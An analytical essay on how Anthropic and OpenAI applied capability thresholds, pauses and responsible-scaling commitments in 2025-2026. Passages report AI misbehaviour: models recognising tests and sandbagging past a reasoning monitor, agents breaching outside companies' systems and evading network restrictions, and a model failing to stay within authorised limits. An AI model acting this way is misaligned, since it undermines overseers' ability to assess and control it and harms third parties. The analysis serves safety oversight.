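In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic reviews internal records, including Slack messages, and places the work on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working without humans). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose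 from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

Anthropic makes these ratings itself, so it decides what counts as close direction and what counts as supervision. Its interests could bias the ratings in either direction, since a company preparing to sell shares may want its product to look powerful, while one that wants to avoid a safety threshold may prefer a lower figure. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to check these measures. They could rate a sample of the same records without knowing Anthropic's ratings, and how much the two sets of ratings differ would show how much the index depends on judgement.

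The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed. The remaining 74% would take 74% of the original time, so research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The 1.35 is an illustration rather than an estimate, because work at AL3 may also be going faster and supervising Claude takes time.

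Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how fast its models' capabilities improve. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if the company's assessment finds that capabilities are improving, or are expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research is the cause, rather than, say, more computing power.

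Applying this test means choosing a scale of capability and a baseline period, comparing the rate of improvement before and after, and working out what caused the difference. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic doing this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that by October 2026 capabilities were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next.) Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

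The threshold's wording allows several readings of these numbers. If normal progress is 1 and current progress is 2, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 1, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8. That falls short if AI has to double the pace by itself, but not if the total has to double with AI as the main cause. Because METR's range extends well below and above 2, a developer could also say the threshold hasn't been met if it needs strong evidence of doubling, but not if it has to rule doubling out. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

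Which models are included matters as much as which standard is used. METR's data included three unreleased models that were better than any released model. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. An outsider who carefully applied Anthropic's rule to public data could therefore reach a different answer from the company.

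A sustained change also takes time to confirm. Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year on some scale, and any one model's score can be off by 3 points. After three months, normal progress would be 2.5 points and doubled progress 5, too close to tell apart. After a year, they would be 10 and 20. Waiting makes the measurement more reliable, but if AI is accelerating research and progress has doubled, models make two years' worth of normal progress during that year. Allowing Anthropic to act on expected progress avoids the delay, but its decision then depends on a forecast.

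Few people can check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drove the speed-up could help others go faster too. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. This makes their judgement slightly easier to trust, since they had no obvious wish to find it.

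### When a model may recognise the test

Models may sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. In the earlier example, a test raised an alarm for 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and a clean result lowered the probability of danger from 10% to 5.3%. If half of the dangerous models that would have triggered the alarm recognised the test and avoided triggering it, the test would raise an alarm for only 30% of dangerous models. A clean result would then lower the probability only to 8.9%, and an alarm would raise it only to about 14%, instead of 25%. A developer that kept using the original likelihood ratios would therefore overreact to both results.

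The table compares the evidence available in each of the four domains. A single testing date or safety margin for all of them would be too slow for cyberattacks and would expire before a biology trial could finish.

| Domain | Speed of evidence | Ceiling | Main error | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Quick for question sets; many months for laboratory trials | Models already outscore experts on question sets | Question sets overstate help to novices; old trials may understate newer models | Developers write many of the quick tests; outside researchers such as Hong and colleagues run trials |
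| Cyberattacks | Fast, with jumps even between versions of one model | Longest time-horizon task is 12 hours; models have completed both simulated attacks | Missing defenders overstate the danger; token limits understate it | AISI, a government body |
| Autonomy | Fast enough to test each major model | Unreliable above 16 hours | The treatment of cheating changes the result many times over | METR, with access from the developer, which reviews the report before publication |
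| AI research | Slow, because a change in pace has to last | No fixed maximum, but a wide range of uncertainty | Misjudging how much of the speed-up AI caused | The developer, with an outside check by METR that the public can see only in part |

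## What developers did when the evidence came

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published decisions on whether models had crossed their thresholds. The table compares six of these decisions with what the company had promised to do. "Not ruled out" means the company hadn't found the ability but wouldn't say the model lacked it.

| Decision | Evidence | Verdict | Response promised | Response taken |
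|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025: Claude Opus 4, help with weapons of mass destruction | Clearly better than its predecessor on stand-in tasks | Not ruled out | Act as though the model had crossed; check that the next level isn't needed | ASL-3 safeguards applied; next level ruled out |
| 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent, High in biology | No "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices | Unproven, but treated as High | Misuse and security safeguards before release | Misuse safeguards applied; security harder to check |
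| 5 February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber | No definitive evidence | Not ruled out | Safeguards against misuse, theft and misbehaviour by the model | OpenAI's fullest cyber safeguards up to then |
| 7 August 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber | Large gains in internal tests; expert assessments | Not ruled out | A halt, but only once a model is Critical | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules |
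| 1 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Crossed | Halt development until Critical-level safeguards are specified | Safeguards declared sufficient; restricted release on 3 September |
| 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Critical in biology | Short of the provisional threshold on all four tests | Not crossed | Nothing beyond High safeguards | High safeguards kept |

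In each of the first four decisions, the company strengthened protections without having found that the model was over the threshold. Thresholds therefore normally took effect as a precaution. Astra's cyber abilities were the only case in which the company later said the model had crossed the threshold.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic settled its response to Claude Opus 4 unusually early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold not to need ASL-3 protections, but had improved on some related tasks. After releasing it, the company decided to give its next most advanced model those protections even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice at running them. Because the decision didn't depend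 on Opus 4's scores, nobody had to argue over them before launch.

The tests still distinguished between models. Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at the same time, improved only modestly and didn't approach the threshold.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow anyone trying to copy a model's large weights file. It reserved the right to remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below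 the threshold.

The timing of one change is harder to justify. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had taken effect eight days earlier, no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Insiders are very difficult to defend against, and the narrower promise may be more realistic. But Anthropic made the change just before it had to keep the promise, when a company has most to gain from easing it.

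A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was puzzled by the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both get the same safeguards, but they differ in what Anthropic has told the public, because applying safeguards provisionally doesn't commit the company to the claim that its model could help someone build a weapon.

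OpenAI took a similar approach to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025, treated the system as High in biology although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quotes a staff member who thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as a model for other developers. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in biology at its release, for the same reason.

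High status requires good security as well as safeguards against misuse. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it claimed to have the required security controls. The reviewer added that the standard was vague and that outsiders could hardly disprove the claim anyway. Users can try to get past a model's refusals, but they can't inspect the company's defences against theft.

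In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold but predicted that its models would cross it in the near future. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* said that its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was also below High. With the third, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had reached High and applied the safeguards. The public forecast was useful because it made it harder for OpenAI to place a third model below the threshold without explaining why.

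Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex less carefully than his company did in its documents. According to Fortune (2026), he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company wrote in its blog post that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. From these statements, a reader could conclude either that OpenAI had found the ability or that it had only failed to rule it out.

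Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework didn't require safeguards for an ability that merely hadn't been ruled out, so its precaution depended more on judgement. The two companies behaved alike, but OpenAI could more easily argue that it had broken no promise if it decided next time that an unproven ability needed no safeguards.

### Astra, from doubt to verdict

In early August 2026, OpenAI's test results for Astra were only a few days old. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out a Critical ability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, allowed work that met them to continue, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The pause went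 beyond what OpenAI's framework literally required, which was a halt only for a model that was Critical.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the company then handled two alarming results that had real faults. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, possibly because it had learned about the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

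In the other case, Astra spent 29 hours breaking into a web browser, and OpenAI's experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. They told Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

OpenAI fixed the tests and ran them again, though either fault would have been a respectable reason to discount an unwelcome result. Fixing and rerunning a test is the right response to a doubtful alarm, but it was uncommon among the cases of selective reading described earlier.

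Some of the evidence suggested that Astra had not crossed the Critical threshold. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. One of the two ways to qualify as Critical is to attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI could have tried to avoid the classification by arguing that one browser and one operating system aren't "many", but on 1 September it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold.

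OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. The framework had promised a halt until OpenAI specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI said the condition for a halt was met, it already considered the condition for ending one met too. This fits the wording of the promise, and the safeguards were substantial, but OpenAI never publicly called a model Critical and kept its development stopped for that reason. The promise would have faced a harder test if OpenAI had given the verdict on 20 August, when much of the security work was unfinished.

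An innocent explanation is that the evidence and the safeguards happened to be ready at about the same time. Outsiders could judge this better if they knew when Astra completed each attack. If the decisive attack came in the last days of August, the verdict was prompt, but if it came in the second week of the month, OpenAI waited until the verdict was much less burdensome.

The threshold affected the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release after its August warning. When Astra came out on 3 September, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration attacks under ordinary access and 92% under a programme for vetted defenders.

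No capability threshold in the table prevented a release. Each model came out with additional safeguards, and Astra launched less than four weeks after the first public doubt. This could mean the thresholds worked as intended, since their purpose is to make developers build safeguards, and a developer that builds them in time does not need to stop.

### Did expensive thresholds need more proof?

A company might take the cautious view of a threshold when the required safeguards are a light burden, and ask for more evidence when they are a heavy one. That burden differs greatly across the companies' thresholds. Anthropic (2026) said that it had applied ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost but that the measures it had outlined for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently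 not possible".

In May 2025, Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, which it was able to put in place, and determined that the model didn't need ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet fully defined. A biased assessor would have reached these conclusions, but an unbiased one could easily have reached them too. A model that might or might not help a science graduate is much less likely to substantially help a state weapons programme, so evidence that leaves the lower threshold in doubt will often be enough to rule out the higher one.

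A year later, Anthropic's verdicts were split in the same way. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it judged that its models had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and it gave the same verdicts in a system card that September. The June card also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The higher threshold in the 2025 policy had covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, with novel weapons as only one example. Under that wording, the finding about Mythos 5 might have been harder to reconcile with a verdict that the threshold had not been crossed.

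OpenAI did not consistently choose the less expensive verdict. It made a finding of Critical in cybersecurity, which was among the most expensive findings available to it. At the same time, it judged that Astra was below High for AI self-improvement, although crossing that threshold would have added almost no cost on paper. OpenAI's framework required only High-level security at that threshold, and Astra already needed this because of its biological and cyber abilities. Saving money on safeguards therefore wasn't a motive for that judgment, though the company could have had another, such as not wanting to announce that its models were speeding up their own development.

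OpenAI's verdict on Critical biological abilities depended on newer tests. It had retired two of its three tests and added three, with thresholds that it called preliminary and expected to change. Swapping tests between models lets a company choose tests that will give the verdict it wants. OpenAI said that it had begun the replacement before it started testing Astra, and it published the results of the retired tests one last time. Astra scored below the threshold on both (11% against 90%, and 0% against 30%), so the old tests would have led to the same verdict.

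OpenAI's method for the lower biological threshold tended to favour finding that Astra had crossed it. Astra refuses many dangerous questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer when calculating an upper estimate of what the model knew. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, past the threshold of 80%. OpenAI also suspected that this test and one other had become too easy to be informative, but still counted them as evidence for treating Astra as High.

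All the "not crossed" verdicts assume that the model did its best on the tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could underperform on a test undetected when told to do so. On one set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose while hiding it, compared with nearly all of those from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score from Astra is therefore weaker evidence of low capability than the same score from Sol, though these experiments don't show that Astra chose to underperform on the official tests.

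### Caution, accuracy and convenience

A developer could report "not ruled out" because it is cautious, because it has judged the evidence accurately and found it balanced, or because it has picked the most comfortable reading. Later evidence can distinguish the first two. Suppose a developer applies safeguards whenever it puts the chance of danger above 5%, and most of its doubtful models are near 10%. If its estimates are right, about nine in ten of those models will turn out to have been harmless. If a developer instead waits until danger is more likely than not, fewer than half of the models it applies safeguards to should turn out to have been harmless. A high rate of false alarms would therefore show that the first developer was cautious, and wouldn't count against its honesty.

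This comparison is possible only if someone keeps testing after launch, because a provisional verdict can't be scored as right or wrong until it is resolved. Anthropic promised to continue evaluating Opus 4, and OpenAI said that laboratory trials might eventually change its view of biological risk. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, however, OpenAI was still treating its newest model as High in biology as a precaution.

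Motivated judgement should show up as a standard of proof that rises with the cost of the safeguards a verdict would require. A rising standard can still be legitimate when deciding whether to adopt a safeguard. In the earlier example, a safeguard was worth having above a 5% chance of danger. One that cost eight times as much and averted the same harm would be worth having only above 40%. If it also averted eight times as much harm, the threshold would again be 5%. But the estimated probability of danger shouldn't depend on what the safeguards cost. The phrase "We cannot rule it out" combines the probability estimate with the decision about safeguards. A developer that published the two separately would let readers see which one had changed.

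A direct test for bias would be to give the same evidence to reviewers who know the wording of the threshold but not the consequences of crossing it. It would be good evidence of bias if they agreed with the company about thresholds that require little of it, but regularly found more demanding thresholds crossed when the company hadn't. Without such a test, the record contains hints both for and against bias. Anthropic's late change to its security promise looks convenient, while OpenAI's repairs to its cyber tests look like an honest attempt to learn what Astra could do.

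### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. The incident led to the most drastic stops of the year. OpenAI immediately paused runs in its research clusters that let its most advanced models execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement-learning training of its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

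OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave both the break-in and the early signs that Astra might be Critical as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's 1 September account attributed the two-week pause to the break-in. Separately, the threshold led OpenAI to require monitoring for all tool-using work with Astra after 7 August, and many jobs stayed paused until they met its strictest security rules. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and the company said that its new security standards had caused great cost and delay.

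Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got around network restrictions during a training run on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Neither account mentions a newly crossed capability threshold.

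The clearest case of a stopped release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to make public in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the model after internal safety tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. That is a finding about alignment rather than capability. A more capable version that respected its limits might well have been released.

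Capability thresholds were badly suited to catching this. They are defined by what a model could do in the hands of an attacker, or if it tried, whereas these decisions depended on what agents did without being asked. OpenAI's framework listed a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards as a subject for research but set no threshold for it. The company decided how to respond to the incidents as they happened, and acknowledged in August that it needed an approach beyond the framework.

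Incidents may also be harder to read selectively than quiz results. A developer can dismiss a quiz as unrepresentative, but it can't easily dismiss a break-in at another company that way, especially when the victim can publish its own account. However, this evidence comes only after someone has been harmed. Without a written rule, the developer also decides how serious an incident must be to trigger a pause, how long the pause lasts and what would justify ending it.

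OpenAI did write one small pre-committed rule. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is more definite than most published thresholds because it sets a deadline and makes pausing the default when the result is unclear.

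Anthropic relied on expected progress when it announced in November that its threshold for faster AI research had been met. It had also acted before it had proof with Opus 4, but it did not say then that a threshold had been met.

### The cases nobody can see

This record covers two companies and a few models, and several of the decisions aren't independent. Once OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, it would have needed a reason to treat GPT-5 differently. The companies also ran most of the tests, chose what to publish and wrote the explanations. For example, OpenAI published the document that made Irregular's findings on Astra public.

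System cards normally accompany a release, so they are a poor place to look for models that a threshold stopped. Suppose a company tests ten models and quietly abandons three because of its thresholds. The public will see seven releases with safeguards and may conclude that the thresholds never stop anything. A company could also set aside an alarming internal test and release the model without mentioning it. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper report and cannot tell how many other models were held back without one.

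## Why developers rewrote their commitments, and the dispute over it

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, before any threshold had required a pause. It had already revised the policy three times in 29 months, and it made four further revisions by 8 July, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. A company that is learning quickly will revise its rules often, so the number of revisions doesn't count against it. The timing matters more, specifically whether the company changes a rule before or after finding out what it would have to give up to follow it.

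The May 2025 revision came late by this measure. Eight days before Anthropic activated the ASL-3 security standard, the revision removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky, who had joined the company full time that January, recalls that employees disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it had to stop a skilled engineer with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such people, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that weaker requirement even without the limits on outgoing data that became a focus of its security work. If he is right, the company left the commitment ambiguous until shortly before it took effect, then chose the less demanding interpretation.

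OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its commitments. In 2025 it allowed itself to relax its requirements in response to rivals. After the Hugging Face breach, it began rewriting its framework and moved towards safety reviews at fixed stages of a model's development. These reviews apply regardless of capability test results, so nobody has to declare a model dangerous to trigger them.

### What version 3.0 changed

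Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research institute, compares the new policy with the earlier one. The table is based on that comparison.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
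| Required safeguards aren't ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No promise to pause |
| Chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of weights by states | Stronger security promised for more capable models | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, Anthropic had to argue that it had made the risk acceptable | One threshold, at which Anthropic pursues goals from a published list |
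| Other dangers | Included radiological and nuclear weapons | Drops these and adds sabotage by a model |
| Public reporting | Mainly about particular models | Overall risk every three to six months, including some unreleased models |

The new policy also reversed a default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't have them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Karnofsky says that Anthropic finds it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have, so the default will often apply. In those cases, the new policy doesn't require the strong safeguards that the old one would have kept.

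Anthropic says the goals in its published Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, was to get better at finding ways past the company's own classifiers. Its internal method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October. The goal fixed the comparison in advance, which few capability thresholds do. But Anthropic also judged the result, and missing the deadline would have caused it little beyond embarrassment.

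Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, one of its regular reports on overall risk, grades its conclusions. It rates one severe kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers learn more from these grades than from a yes or no, but they can't tell what Anthropic would do if a grade got worse. The report also lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons since the previous report, so readers comparing verdicts over time have to check which wording applied.

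### When a finding costs too much

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has given the fullest defence of it. He has a personal interest in defending it, since he now works at Anthropic and has family ties to the company. He also helped invent the approach that version 3.0 replaced, and he accepts some of the blame for that approach's faults.

According to Karnofsky, people at Anthropic generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed attackers for a model above the upper weapons or research threshold. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such a model within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

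Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky thought it would also have done the public little good, because other developers would have continued their work. The people assessing the models had a strong reason to conclude that each one was below the threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky reports "distortive pressures" on their work but doesn't think they made any unreasonable judgments.

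Karnofsky's account of the pressure is easier to believe than his account of the judgements because it reflects badly on his employer, although it also supports the change he wanted. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, likewise wrote that the original approach had distorted incentives. But if Kunda is right about motivated reasoning, people can sincerely believe that their biased judgements were fair. Karnofsky's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the judgements were sound, and outsiders can't check them without access to the internal discussions.

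The pressure would matter less if everyone could see the danger by the time a model crossed a threshold. METR's 2023 description of the idea imagined that a developer invoking the escape clause would announce an immediate risk of catastrophe and ask governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to assume a single line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, even with a laboratory trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

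Anthropic calls this grey zone a "zone of ambiguity" and says its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act. Karnofsky expects that a developer that paused alone there would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't think he could define them well enough to promise to pause.

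He still thinks commitments can be useful. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to make its models hard to jailbreak for certain dangerous purposes, and he believes the company would have achieved much less without it. Researchers prioritized the classifiers, and departments with different managers and goals had to cooperate to run them. He thinks the standard worked because it was ambitious but achievable. For the next level, by contrast, Anthropic could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope it wouldn't have to meet the requirements soon.

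Karnofsky's solution is to attach lighter consequences to findings. A Risk Report only has to describe the risk, whatever it is, so its writers don't have to argue that the company meets a standard. He expects them to be more honest as a result. He thinks the prospect of embarrassment and a bad performance review will still get people to meet the Roadmap's goals.

### A finding under the lighter rules

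Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is a rough test of the claim about honesty. While preparing to sell shares, the company amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for faster AI research. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company also admitted it hadn't always recognised significant acceleration straight away and might miss it again. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of the company's progress, Anthropic announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold, Zinner reports.

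Anthropic based the finding on expected progress rather than on a released model. The day before the second amendment, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that put the model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Under version 3.0, the finding obliged Anthropic only to pursue goals on its Roadmap. People had understood the older policy to require security against state attackers at its upper research threshold, so Anthropic would have found it much harder to admit crossing that threshold.

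The episode fits Karnofsky's prediction, but it has other explanations. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, and some may like news that its research is accelerating. METR had also just published similar findings, and its researcher Ajeya Cotra had said that the threshold already looked crossed, according to thezvi. Any of these could have made Anthropic more candid without a change in the policy.

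### What people thought the promise was

People who rely on a commitment need to know whether its author can drop it when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's policy always allowed the company to revise it. In the critics' view, a pause therefore depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea at the time, and the public could learn from the thresholds only when those leaders would have to consider it.

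The critics have evidence that people expected more. The most detailed collection is in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. When another critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that it was "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it.

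Hubinger has since explained that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. That is a fair reading of his words, but a reader of the exchange could easily have concluded that the lines were firm. Someone deciding whether to trust the company would want to know both where the lines were and whether they might move. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by the time of the essay its price was close to zero.

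Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, wrote that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary promises when governments might have considered stricter rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but disputed the point about regulation because the company had hoped that lawmakers would copy the commitments. He also said that many employees had shown "pretty poor judgement" in presenting the commitments as ironclad.

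Karnofsky replied that he had always described these policies as provisional, which Habryka accepts. He also said he had seen few concrete examples of who had promised what, or who had made plans because of it. People rarely publish their reasons for taking a job, so a lack of public examples isn't strong evidence that nobody made such plans.

Defenders can also point to the escape clause, which made the promise conditional from the start. But Williams and Freund found that in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader clause about rivals dates from 2024. As thezvi points out, even that clause was based on the assumption that Anthropic would add only a small risk to one someone else had created. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross a threshold before its rivals do.

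The critics accept that there could be good reasons to drop Anthropic's old rule. Habryka called the policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks stopping merely because of the policy would look like self-sabotage. He still says people who break promises should answer for it, even when breaking them is the right decision.

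That disagreement is about what gives commitments their force. No court enforces a voluntary promise, so the main penalty for breaking one is public anger and lost trust in the company. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser rule is worse, and he cites the hostility to revisions as a reason to make fewer binding promises. For thezvi, that hostility was the enforcement mechanism. If people stopped minding when a company loosened its rules, its next promise would be less credible, however well justified the last change was.

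Karnofsky concedes that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but he thinks the alternative is worse, because a company can bind itself to something that turns out not to help. Chris Painter of METR worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises a little at a time and no single step sets off an alarm. Each Risk Report in a series could find slightly more risk than the last and reasonably conclude that the increase was too small to justify stopping.

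### An unplanned pause

In the same essay, thezvi also pre-committed to an update. He expected Anthropic to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse to go ahead at almost any level of risk. He committed to saying publicly that he had been wrong if the company ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly".

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the setbacks costly and said that the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. thezvi hadn't defined an extended period, so it is unclear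 whether six weeks counts as one.

Karnofsky had predicted that a policy like Anthropic's would not cause any leading developer to slow down significantly on its own. The policy hadn't required Anthropic's delay, so the delay doesn't contradict him, but it weakens the idea that a company can't realistically slow down alone. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic itself will decide whether it is satisfied, with a trained workforce and a great deal of computing power waiting.

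### The response or the judge

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because the company was unlikely to pause anyway, and they valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

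A fourth option was to keep the strong response and let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's account of the pressure involves both a finding that would seriously hurt Anthropic and assessors who work for the company. Version 3.0 removed the harmful consequences of such a finding but left the decision with Anthropic's own assessors. If the distortion comes mainly from those consequences, his solution is right, but if it comes from letting the company judge its own case, Anthropic may have given up a strong response unnecessarily.

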